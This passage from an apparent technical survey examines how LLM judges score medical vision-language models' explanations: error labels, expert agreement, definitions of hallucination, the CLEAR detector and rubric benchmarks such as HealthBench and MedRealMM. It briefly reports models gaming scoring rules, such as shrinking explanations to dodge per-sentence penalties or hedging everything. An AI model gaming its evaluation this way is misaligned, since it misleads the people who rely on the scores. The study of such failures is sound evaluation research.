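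The reasoning figures may also be too high, because the labelling can count one error twice. In a worked example from *Medical thinking with multiple images*, a woman had abscesses behind both nipples, and GPT-5 diagnosed papillomas, which are small growths inside a milk duct. It had misread the ultrasound as showing a solid nodule in a duct, and the MRI as showing a small lesion without inflammation. A breast imaging expert marked both steps as image errors, then marked the next step, where GPT-5 called these findings classic for a papilloma, as a reasoning error. But a solid nodule in a duct does suggest a papilloma, so the error in that step came from the misread images. Under the project's own definition, a step that starts from wrong facts should not count as a reasoning error.

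The same expert marked as false the step that discharge from a single duct of one breast suggests a problem within that duct. The inference was sound given the recorded history, which described the discharge that way. The patient made clear only later that both breasts were affected.

Double counting could also distort comparisons between right and wrong answers. Of GPT-5's false steps, 28% had a reasoning label when its diagnosis was right, compared with 45% when it was wrong. An explanation that ends in the wrong diagnosis has more conclusions that can inherit an error, so part of the increase may not come from worse logic.

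The critical label is also hard to interpret. When GPT-5's diagnosis was right, 592 of 3,903 steps (15%) were false, but only 4% of the critical steps were. This suggests that many errors in those explanations were incidental. When the diagnosis was wrong, the judge still marked 75% of the critical steps true. The model may often have reached a wrong diagnosis from true statements. The judge may also have taken "critical" to mean important for the correct diagnosis, in which case a false step that led to the wrong diagnosis might not count as critical.

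A label of this kind must specify what a statement is critical to. The diagnosis of right pneumothorax doesn't depend on the shifted windpipe, but the decision to decompress the chest does. A judge that marked statements as critical only when they mattered to the diagnosis would treat the candidate's most dangerous mistake as minor.

### How far the experts agreed

The check against clinicians compared the judge with two medical experts, who had found 44 errors in 202 steps from 50 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 between the experts, 0.84 between the judge and one expert, and 0.70 between the judge and the other. If each rater called about 22% of the steps false, a kappa of 0.70 would mean about 21 disagreements, which is about 10% of the steps but nearly half the number of errors.

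All three kappas cover only the true-or-false verdicts. The project reports none for the critical label or the error types, so the finding that 69.2% of critical errors were misread images depends on two labels of unknown reliability. The experts also found that misread images were the most common error, which supports the broad conclusion. However, they attributed 23% of the false steps to reasoning, while the judge attributed 39% of GPT-5's false steps to reasoning across the whole test set. The gap could arise because the samples differ or because the judge applies the reasoning label too often.

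Text-only work on patient records suggests that error types are harder to judge than correctness. For *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians reviewed answers to 79 questions that GPT-4o-mini had already judged. GPT-4o-mini matched their majority verdict on correctness 96.2% of the time. Agreement on the type of error was 89% for reasoning errors, 83% for omissions and 73% for hallucinations. The judge and the physicians worked from shortened records, which made it hard to tell whether a model had invented a fact or reasoned badly from a real one.

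### What splitting can lose

"This is therefore a tension pneumothorax" makes little sense by itself, because "this" and "therefore" refer to earlier statements. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a text-only study of medical reasoning, the judge sees the question, the options, the correct answer and one step at a time. Such a judge can tell that the diagnosis is wrong, but not that it follows from an earlier statement that misread the windpipe.

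Some faults appear only when statements are read together. *PRMBench* (2025), a test of judges for mathematical reasoning, includes steps that contradict each other and chains of reasoning that are circular. A medical explanation might infer a collapsed lung from absent lung markings, then cite the collapsed lung as proof that the markings are absent. Each statement would pass if judged alone. MedThinkVQA gives the judge all the steps in order, although results from Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a judge does better when it sees only the relevant ones.

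Splitting an explanation into statements can also remove its expressions of uncertainty. A splitter told to produce short, clear statements might turn "the windpipe may be shifted" into "the windpipe is shifted". MedThinkVQA's splitting prompt asks for the original meaning to be kept but has no rule about uncertainty. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* tells the judge to ignore hedging, so that a confident or cautious tone does not affect the verdict. This makes sense for comparing the medical facts in two models' explanations, but in patient care the hedge can change what a clinician should do. A possible tension pneumothorax is a reason to check breathing and blood pressure at once, while a definite one is a reason for needle decompression. A judge of clinical explanations should therefore keep the hedge and score whether it was warranted.

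The most serious weakness of judging statement by statement is that it can miss what the candidate leaves out. In one MedThinkVQA case, nine CT images showed three separate compressions, affecting the duodenum, the vein from the left kidney and a vein in the pelvis. GPT-5 described the compressed duodenum accurately, remarked that other compressions "may be present" and chose a diagnosis that covered only the duodenum. A judge could mark nearly every statement true without recording that GPT-5 had failed to identify the two compressed veins.

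A model can even learn to exploit this. Jung and colleagues used their sentence-level verdicts to train models, and one of the methods they compared subtracted a fixed penalty for each invalid sentence. With that method, explanations shrank to an average of 1.4 sentences, so there were few sentences to penalise.

Omissions therefore need a check that starts from the reference and looks for each required finding in the explanation. Asking a judge to count what is missing may not be enough. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports. Every combination of model and prompt they tested undercounted the missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one.

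## What counts as a hallucination

A judge could find anything from zero to three hallucinations in the pneumothorax explanation, depending on how its instructions define the word. Researchers use "hallucination" for at least four kinds of statement:

- one that the image contradicts
- one that the image does not support, which includes the contradicted ones
- one that medical knowledge contradicts
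- one that does not appear in the expert reference

| Statement | Image contradicts it | Image does not support it | Medical knowledge contradicts it | Not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pleural line | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Absent lung markings | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Shifted windpipe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Rib fracture | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Tension pneumothorax | No | Yes | No | Yes |
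| **Hallucinations** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

The tension pneumothorax is the debatable entry. A central windpipe counts against it, so a strict judge might say the image contradicts it. But the diagnosis also depends on the patient's breathing and blood pressure, which an X-ray doesn't show. None of the five statements contradicts medical knowledge, because the candidate is right about tension pneumothorax in general and wrong only about this patient.

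A statement can also contradict the patient's record. *CuraView* (2026), a text-only project on hospital discharge summaries, looks only for such errors. It calls them faithfulness hallucinations, as opposed to factual hallucinations, which contradict established knowledge.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that these definitions differ mainly in what they treat as the truth. A test designer has to choose the sources of truth and decide which one takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and a text contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. If the reference is the only source of truth, the rib fracture claim is unknown. It becomes false only if the designer also assumes that the reference lists every visible finding.

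Tests that compare a generated text with a reference often implicitly treat any mismatch as a hallucination, which can produce absurd results. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports, describes an earlier labelling program that used different vocabularies for the generated and reference reports. "Pulmonary edema" in a generated report could never match the reference label "Edema", so every mention counted as a hallucination. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) avoids the word "hallucination" for such comparisons and uses "automated report-label discordance" instead, partly because the radiologist's report may omit a visible finding.

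### Omissions and hedged statements

Some definitions also include what a model leaves out. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), for example, lists the omission of clinically significant findings as a type of hallucination. A hallucination rate that includes omissions is hard to act on, because a model that describes more will omit less but also have more chances to invent something.

A combined count can also count one mistake twice. If the candidate reports a shifted windpipe when the windpipe is central, a careless judge could record both an invention and an omission. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-only method for comparing radiology reports that avoids this. The method pairs findings that concern the same structure and abnormality, even when one report affirms what the other denies, and counts the conflict once.

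Methods differ in how they treat hedged statements. Suppose the candidate had written "the windpipe may be shifted". *When Retrieval Hurts* would not count this as a hallucination, because it treats uncertain mentions as negative. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring chest X-ray reports, would count it as one, because it treats hedged findings as present. Corbière and colleagues grade certainty as a separate attribute, but any hedge about a finding that the reference treats as critical makes the match incorrect.

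If a judge never counts hedged claims as hallucinations, a model can avoid penalties by adding "possibly" to everything. If the judge treats hedged claims as firm statements, it penalizes a mistaken but honest "possibly" as heavily as a false certainty. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping "X is true" and "X is likely true" as separate claims, which lets the judge score whether the hedge was warranted. A hedge might be warranted on a blurred or rotated X-ray, but if the windpipe is plainly central, "may be shifted" is still an error, though a smaller one than "is shifted".

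### Separate verdicts for seeing, knowing and reasoning

*ClinHallu* judges three stages of an explanation separately instead of applying a single definition of hallucination. Its 7,031 questions come from four existing sets of medical image questions. Each candidate model must describe the image without making a diagnosis, recall relevant medical knowledge without mentioning the image, and then combine the two to reach an answer. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, compares each stage with its own reference and decides whether the stage contains a hallucination.

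What counts as a hallucination depends on the stage. In the visual stage, the judge flags invented, unsupported or materially wrong observations. In the knowledge stage, it also flags irrelevant material, so a true medical fact can count if it is irrelevant. In the reasoning stage, it flags unsupported leaps, though these are really faults of logical correctness.

To avoid counting an early error twice, the researchers correct each stage before judging the next. The candidate model receives the reference description of the image before it recalls knowledge, and both that description and the reference knowledge before it reasons. In the pneumothorax case, the description would include the central position of the windpipe. If the model still concluded that there was a tension pneumothorax, the error would come from its reasoning rather than from misreading the image.

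The table gives results for four of the eleven models, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Correct answers | Visual hallucinations | Knowledge hallucinations | Reasoning hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

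All eleven models hallucinated most often in the visual stage and least often in the reasoning stage. Part of the gap may come from the yes-or-no verdict, since a description of ten structures has more chances to contain an error than a single inference does. MedGemma-4B's high figure for the reasoning stage partly reflects incomplete output, which would not ordinarily count as hallucination.

The most common kind of hallucination did not always reduce accuracy the most. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, supplying the reference description raised accuracy by 15.5 points on average, while the reference knowledge raised it by 4.6. On the harder MedXpertQA, the description added 13.8 points and the knowledge 33.4, even though visual hallucinations were still more frequent there (about 61% against 43%). But the reference knowledge may also have contained hints about the answer, because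 the model that wrote it had seen the image and the project kept only references that supported the correct answer.

In one MedXpertQA case, a young athlete had torn a small piece of bone from the front of the pelvis. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead described a fracture at the top of the thigh bone and named the wrong muscle as the cause. Giving the model correct facts about where each muscle attaches did not help while it still used its own description of the image. It named the right muscle when both the description and the facts were corrected.

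The references are the weak point of the design. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote them, and the automatic filter checked only that all three stages were present and that they supported the correct answer. A reference could therefore pass with an invented detail that was irrelevant to the answer. Qwen models also did the judging and accounted for seven of the eleven candidates.

Two people from the project's own group, both with medical backgrounds, checked the judge on a tenth of the questions. Cohen's kappa between judge and human averaged 0.83 for the visual stage, 0.79 for knowledge and 0.81 for reasoning, only slightly below the agreement between the two people (0.86, 0.82 and 0.82). This is good evidence that the judge applies the project's labels much as a person would, but the check didn't measure how often the references are wrong.

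### Visually irrelevant hallucinations

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. A visually irrelevant hallucination is an explicit statement by a model that can be checked against the image and that the image contradicts or does not adequately support. The definition excludes omissions and anything that the image alone cannot settle. The name is slightly misleading, because a false statement about the windpipe is still relevant to a chest X-ray. In the running example, only the statement about the shifted windpipe clearly qualifies, because the need for decompression depends on the patient's condition.

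The researchers' detector, CLEAR, needs no reference when it runs. It works on one phrase at a time:

1. A language model's response is split into short clinical phrases.
2. A second model marks the part of the image that each phrase seems to describe.
3. CLEAR blurs that part and asks the original model the same question again.
4. It measures how closely any phrase in the new response matches the old one, and how much the match between phrase and image has weakened.
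5. A small statistical model turns these measurements into a risk between 0 and 1.

If a model still writes "the windpipe is shifted" after the windpipe is blurred, it probably didn't get the statement from the windpipe. This test helps show where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. If a model mistakes a real shadow for a shifted windpipe, blurring the shadow would change the statement even though it is false. A true statement such as "no fluid around the lungs" might remain after blurring because models write it about most chest X-rays. Negative or normal phrases made up 79.6% of the detector's false alarms and 87.4% of its misses, although such phrases are also common in chest X-ray reports.

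Zou and colleagues tested CLEAR on responses from four models to four sets of images. Their main measure was the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen hallucinated phrase than to a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give 50%. CLEAR scored between 68% and 80%, and beat all eight other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and image set. With MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, a large chest X-ray collection, it scored 79.8%, against 76.6% for the best of the other methods.

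However, the labels in this test do not match the definition. Two language models compared each response with the reference text, without using the image, and the researchers kept the labels on which both agreed. In one published example, "the ribs and clavicles appear intact" is labeled as supported and a heart shifted to the left is labeled as hallucinated, although the radiologist's report mentions neither the ribs nor a displaced heart. Both labels may be right, but neither can be confirmed from the report.

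A smaller test has better labels. The researchers took 100 supported phrases and made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as the side of the body or the severity. Two clinicians reviewed all 200 phrases with their images. CLEAR scored 80.1% on phrases for radiology reports and 82.1% on phrases for question answering, about three points better than the best competing method in each case. It still gave the supported phrase a higher risk than the false one in roughly one comparison in five.

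### Why a plausible description proves little

A model can make a true statement about an image without getting it from the image. A pneumothorax usually comes with a visible pleural line, so a model that guessed the diagnosis from a history of sudden chest pain could describe the line without using the image.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested for this by changing the images. They gave 400 medical questions to three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B: one with no extra medical training, one trained on medical questions in text, and one trained on questions with images. Each version answered with the correct image, a plain grey image, and another random image from the same question set. A program then searched the explanations for visual claims, meaning descriptions of the image that go beyond the wording of the question.

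| Version | Responses with a visual claim | Responses with a claim and the same answer for the wrong image | Share of responses with a claim where the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 68% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text | 74% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Trained on images | 70% | 43% | 60.9% |

The version trained on images had the best accuracy but was the least likely to change its answer when the image changed. One question was whether the liver in an abdominal CT scan was normal. When the researchers substituted a chest X-ray, the answer from the version trained on text included a caveat that chest X-rays don't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver's size, shape and density as normal.

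Zafar and colleagues call the middle column a rate of hallucinated visual reasoning, which overstates what it measures. Two different patients can both have normal livers, so a model that reads both images correctly should give the same answer. The measure also records only whether the answer changed, and the visual claim may have changed with the image even when the answer did not. The researchers planned to check 50 wrong answers per model by hand, but they report no results from that check. Their figures show that models often use visual language when their answer doesn't depend on the particular image, but not how many of the visual claims were false.

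Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one, so reading an explanation more closely would not show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares responses with and without an image for this reason. A judge can check whether "a pleural line is visible" is true, but it should not give the model credit for having looked at the image. Whether judges themselves use the image is a separate problem.

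### Findings that the reference does not mention

A judge still needs a rule for the rib fracture. Suppose another candidate reports fluid around the lung where there is none, and the reference doesn't mention fluid either. Three rules are in use, and they make different mistakes:

| Rule | Real rib fracture | Invented fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as false | False alarm | Caught |
| Count it as uncertain | Left open | Missed, unless someone checks it later |
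| Check it against the image | Accepted if the judge sees the fracture, otherwise a false alarm | Caught if the judge sees that there is no fluid, otherwise missed |

Corbière and colleagues count an abnormal finding as false if the reference doesn't mention it. They exempt normal findings because radiologists vary in how many they write down. The rule is reasonable when the reference is a full radiology report, which should list every important abnormality. It is much riskier when the reference is a short explanation written to answer one question, such as the pneumothorax reference, because more true findings are wrongly counted as false when the reference leaves more out.

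*MED-COREASONER* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses the second rule for a text-only judge of long medical answers. The prompt tells the judge, GPT-4o, to treat a detail it cannot verify from the reference "as uncertain rather than incorrect" and not to penalise harmless, correct additions. A judge following this prompt would not penalise the rib fracture, but it would also not penalise an invented finding that the reference doesn't mention.

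Schwartz and colleagues use the image and no reference at all. A vision-language model estimates the probability *I* that each finding on a list of 69 is present, partly by answering both "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?". A second model marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report. Before weighting for clinical relevance and confidence, the points are:

- asserted: *I* − 0.75
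- denied: 0.25 − *I*
- unmentioned: 0

If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rib fracture, a report that mentions the fracture gains 0.15 points. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 to fluid, a report that asserts fluid loses 0.65 points. A report that omits a finding loses no points but misses any credit it could have earned for mentioning it. A separate count of false findings includes only assertions with a probability below 0.25, so omissions do not affect it.

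This rule depends on the accuracy of the model that reads the image. If that model gave the real fracture a probability of 0.1, the candidate would lose 0.65 for correctly reporting it. Two radiologists checked 200 reports, half of them written by models, on 100 chest X-rays. The rank correlation between the method's count of false findings and theirs was 0.29, which is too weak to settle a dispute about a single finding. Agreement on omissions was similar at 0.295, but the two radiologists reached only 0.386 with each other.

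### Scores and counts

Gao and colleagues have their judge rate hallucination from 1 to 5, where 5 means none, 3 means "some uncertain additions" and 1 means clear hallucinations or fabricated facts. This scale partly undermines the prompt's rule. An explanation that adds only the real rib fracture could get a 3, because the judge cannot verify the fracture from the reference.

The scale also mixes how many statements lack support, how sure the judge is that they are false, and how much harm they could do. The pneumothorax candidate contains a fabricated finding, which suggests a 1, but three of its five statements are true, so another judge might give it a 2 or 3.

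Averages are harder still to interpret. On 200 questions in English, GPT-5.1 averaged 4.385 for hallucination and the researchers' own system averaged 4.460, a total difference of 15 points. That could mean that fifteen answers each scored one point higher, or that about four went from clear fabrication to none, which would matter far more to patients.

A count of unsupported statements avoids some of this if it comes with the number of statements checked and the severity of each error. Severity matters because many errors are trivial. When Corbière and colleagues had radiologists compare 300 altered CT reports with the originals, the radiologists considered only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged clinically significant. The project's own method sorts findings into four levels of urgency, and tension pneumothorax is an example of the highest. In the running example, the record would list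 two of the five statements as unsupported: the shifted windpipe and the tension pneumothorax inferred from it. It would list the rib fracture separately, as missing from the reference but confirmed on the image.

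## Turning criteria into scores

A list of separate errors helps a developer decide what to fix, but comparing two models usually takes a single number. That number depends on how much a missed rib fracture counts compared with wrongly advising someone to put a needle in a patient's chest. With some rubrics the judge sets this weighting while scoring, and with others the rubric's author sets it beforehand.

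### Three forms of rubric

This example uses the pneumothorax candidate again, along with the shorter explanation that gives the same diagnosis but mentions only the pleural line and the absent lung markings. All the scores and weights in the example are invented.

A judge that gives one overall score from 1 to 5 has to weigh the criteria itself. It might give a 3 both to the original candidate, which is detailed but contains a serious error, and to the shorter one, which is accurate but leaves a lot out. The scores are equal although the faults are quite different.

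When each criterion has its own scale, the judge scores each one separately and a formula combines the scores. Suppose both explanations get 4 for logical correctness. The original gets 2 for freedom from hallucination and 4 for completeness, while the shorter one gets 5 and 2. With equal weights, the shorter explanation scores higher, 3.7 to 3.3. If completeness counts double, the original scores higher, 3.5 to 3.25.

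The remaining form is a list of yes-or-no items written for the case, each with a weight:

| Item | Weight | Original | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses a right pneumothorax | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Describes the pleural line | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Describes the absent lung markings | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| States that the windpipe is not shifted | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the rib fracture | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommends immediate decompression without evidence of tension | −10 | −10 | 0 |
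| **Total** | | **6** | **12** |

Dividing by the 20 positive points available gives 0.30 for the original explanation and 0.60 for the shorter one. Without the negative item, the original would have scored 0.80 and won. With any penalty below 4 points, it would still have scored higher than the shorter one, despite being dangerous.

The calculation follows HealthBench, a text-only test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out its rule:

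score = (sum of the weights of all items met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

They then raise any result below 0 to 0. A negative item counts as "met" when the response does the undesirable thing.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a general survey, describes a move from single scores towards separate dimensions and yes-or-no checks. It also cites evidence that rubrics written for a particular question far outperform generic ones.

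### Describing the points on a scale

A prompt can make scores less ambiguous by describing what each point on the scale means. Such rubrics were the most common kind of prompt in the 134 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, but most of the evidence supporting them comes from general text tasks.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o's scores correlated with human ones. The correlation was 0.67 when the prompt included both written criteria and a reference answer, 0.64 without the reference answer, and 0.59 without the criteria. Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

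The design of the scale also affects newer judges' ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for toxicity and for positive or negative sentiment. Prompts that described every point on the scale and added examples brought the toxicity ratings closer to human ones but made almost no difference for sentiment. The descriptions and examples were added together, so the gain may have come mostly from the examples. Judges also overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" when it was only the midpoint.

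Describing every point on a scoring scale is a convention more than a proven need. There is better evidence for describing the two ends, and a medical rubric should also state what score to give an explanation that contains a single dangerous fabrication.

### Overlapping criteria and the cost of one error

Misreading the windpipe can lower the candidate's scores for hallucination, completeness and safety at once. In the item list, the misreading already loses the candidate the 4 points for a central windpipe and leads to the 10-point penalty. If the author added "states that the windpipe is shifted" with a weight of −5, the candidate would lose 19 of the 20 points for one misreading.

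A HealthBench example from Ravichandran and colleagues has this kind of overlap. A user asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The items shown are:

- tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- gives a specific dose of clotting factor (+8)

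The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help. It scored −3 out of 25, which becomes 0. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. A 20-point penalty for one omission may be right when the patient could die, but an author who writes rubric items one at a time could also create a penalty that large by accident.

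One way to avoid penalizing the same error twice is to allow more than two outcomes for an item. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this for three of its five dimensions. A response earns full points for meeting an item, half for partly meeting it if the item allows partial credit, and nothing for an omission. An error subtracts half the item's points. On the windpipe item, "not shifted" would score 4 points, no mention 0 and "shifted" −2. The misreading would then lower the score more than an omission, without needing a separate item.

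Another way is to merge similar items. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped HealthBench items by meaning, had experts refine the groups, and reduced them to 29 general criteria. This cuts repetition, but a general criterion about accurate findings would no longer specify where the windpipe is.

A rubric item can also contain too many requirements. In *MedRealMM*, a test on real online consultations with images, one item for a case of athlete's foot offered 8 points for advising a full course of treatment and giving a tip on daily care. A physician asked for a split, which produced a 5-point item for the treatment advice and a 3-point item for the tip. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that a response with only the treatment advice no longer earns all 8 points. But under their grading prompt, an item with two requirements fails if either is missing, so a judge that followed the prompt would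 have given such a response 0 points before the split and 5 after.

No published comparison seems to have tested how far one error should be allowed to lower a score. Until one does, rubric writers can at least work out the total deduction for each likely error before they use a rubric.

### Fatal errors and caps

Enough true detail can outweigh a negative item. Suppose the author adds three more findings to the rubric, worth 4 points each, and only the original candidate reports them. It now scores 18 out of 32, or 0.56, while the shorter explanation falls to 0.38. The original candidate scores higher again, even though its advice to decompress the chest is as dangerous as before.

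A cap prevents this. The rubric's author might decide that no explanation with potentially fatal advice can score above 0.2, however many findings it gets right. But the whole score then depends on one verdict. If the judge misreads "decompress if the patient deteriorates" as a call for immediate decompression, a good explanation drops to 0.2. A clinician should therefore check every verdict that triggers a cap.

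Caps have a clear rationale, but apparently no one has published a test of them in this setting. The most similar rule that has been tested penalises incomplete answers rather than dangerous ones. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a text-only test with 30 yes-or-no items per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 items. Credit then rises with each further item, so an answer that meets 15 scores 28.6%. The rule lowered every model's score but ranked the eleven models in the same order as the plain percentage of items met.

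Accounts of HealthBench differ on how to treat scores below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to 0, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets a single conversation score below zero. With a penalty of −20 for the needle advice, the original pneumothorax candidate would score −0.2. If the designer raises this to 0 before averaging, the dangerous explanation lowers the model's average no more than a blank page would.

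### Separate calls and written reasons

A judge can score every criterion in one reply or score each one in a separate call. Separate calls are meant to avoid the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the scores for others. For example, a judge that has just marked the windpipe statement as false might also mark down the candidate's logic, even though the logic was sound.

There is little sign so far that it matters much whether a model judges criteria separately or together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three inexpensive models judge 5,003 text-only pairs of a response and a criterion, both one at a time and with the whole rubric shown. The main conclusions held either way, though the exact figures changed. They mainly tested whether simpler classifiers could replace such judges, so the study did not directly test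 the halo effect. Separate calls are still a reasonable precaution where the budget allows.

Many prompts also ask for a reason before the score. A reason can influence the score only if it comes first. Yamauchi and colleagues found that when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference, asking for reasons raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.49. When the prompt had both, reasons made little difference (0.67 with them, 0.66 without). Similarly, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing the internal reasoning of the ten models they tested didn't change how accurately or leniently the models marked answers to hard questions.

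A written reason is still useful to the person checking the judge. If the judge fails the candidate on the rib fracture item, the reason may show that it missed the sentence or that it required the exact rib to be named. Like any model's explanation, though, the reason may not reflect how the judge reached its decision.

### Who writes the items

Physicians wrote the ClinConsensus cases and items, which took 8 to 16 hours per case, plus 2 to 4 hours for an independent review. MedRealMM reduced this work by having Claude Opus 4.7 draft the items and weights from the case and the doctor's original reply. Over three rounds, physicians commented on the draft and the model revised it. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the models under test, so the items could favour it, just as references drafted by a model could favour that model.

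*PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, sets rules for its rubric writers. Each item must be a complete sentence that makes sense by itself, with a yes-or-no answer where possible. Writers assign up to 10 points by clinical importance and can deduct up to 10 for misleading content. They also receive several AI-written answers to test the rubric on. These rules are sensible, but the weights are still one group's opinion of what matters.

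Having a model repair unclear items afterwards can make judges agree more with one another, but they may still not read the items as a clinician would. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this kind of repair with five judges on three text-only collections, using an editor model to rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with one another on a collection of summaries, but on HealthBench neither their agreement with one another nor their agreement with humans improved enough to meet the targets set in advance. In all three collections, agreement with humans was slightly lower than after similar edits to randomly chosen clauses, though the differences could be due to chance.

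### HealthBench

According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 items for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 items per conversation. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and collected physicians' verdicts to check it.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed those verdicts. The set contains 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 response-item pairs, usually with two physicians per pair. OpenAI had reported that physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709. This measure averages how well a judge identifies met and unmet items, so a judge gains little by calling everything met.

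By a different count, physicians were split on 22.5% of the combinations. They disagreed most about whether a response sought missing information (30.0%) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least about the expression of uncertainty (19.2%). But the item alone explained only about 4–7% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation depended on the particular response and item together.

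Missing information in the conversation made a larger difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where details were missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. In the pneumothorax case, physicians might well disagree about the advice to decompress if the record gave no blood pressure or breathing rate. Adding those details could settle more disputes than rewording the item, although missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation.

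These results concern 34 items that recur across many conversations, so they give little idea of how reliably anyone can judge the thousands of items each written for a single case. Newer judges have not clearly exceeded the earlier range. In a sample of HealthBench responses, the three inexpensive judges tested by Rao and Callison-Burch matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70–80% of items.

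### MedRealMM

MedRealMM has 5,620 cases from a Chinese internet hospital in which patients sent photographs, scans or laboratory reports. A model must write the doctor's next message. Each case has 3 to 19 items with weights from −20 to 20. The scoring formula is the same as HealthBench's, with negative scores raised to 0 in each case.

The weights affect the comparison with real doctors much as they did in the pneumothorax example. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive items than the doctors did in their original replies, but the doctors scored higher overall because their replies triggered fewer negative items.

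To check the scoring, Zhou and colleagues took Claude Opus 4.7's responses to 200 cases, with 1,797 items in all. A physician panel and three judges applied the same rubrics. The last column is Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

| Rater | Average score | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physician panel | 59.5 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.7 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 52.0 | 0.82 |
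| GPT-5 | 49.3 | 0.81 |

Agreement among the three judges was higher, at 0.87–0.89, so they shared some differences from the physicians. All three were stricter than the physicians. Most of the disagreement was over positive items, which cover what a response did right and which physicians more readily accepted as met. GPT-5's agreement with physicians was 0.77 on positive items and 0.92 on negative items, which cover what a response did wrong.

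The grading prompt may be part of the reason, since it tells the judge to be strict. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar pattern outside medicine. Judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said that a response failed an item, but less often when the experts said that it passed. The researchers suspect that the experts gave more credit for partly meeting a requirement.

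A judge that is equally strict with every model would lower all the scores without changing the ranking. The check used responses from only one model, so it cannot show whether the judges are equally strict with others. Uneven strictness could change the ranking, since the gap between physicians' and judges' scores was 7 to 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 led the next model by less than 6 points on another sample of 200 cases.

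The consultations include images, but the printed grading prompt has places only for the dialogue, the response and the item. A judge given only that text has to rely on the item writers to have read the images correctly.

### ClinConsensus

ClinConsensus covers 2,500 Chinese cases and gives all 30 items in a case the same weight. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious an error is, and leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. In the pneumothorax example, if the negative item becomes "does not recommend unnecessary decompression" and all six items count equally, each explanation meets four. Missing the rib fracture then lowers the score as much as recommending a needle that the patient doesn't need.

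Two groups of physicians, one of 90 and the other of 45, judged eleven models' responses to 250 cases. With 30 items per response, this gave 82,500 decisions per group. Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model that wrote the responses, with an average of 0.77. The judges compared with each group as follows:

| Judge | Macro-F1 with the group of 90 | Macro-F1 with the group of 45 |
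|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.84 | 0.81 |

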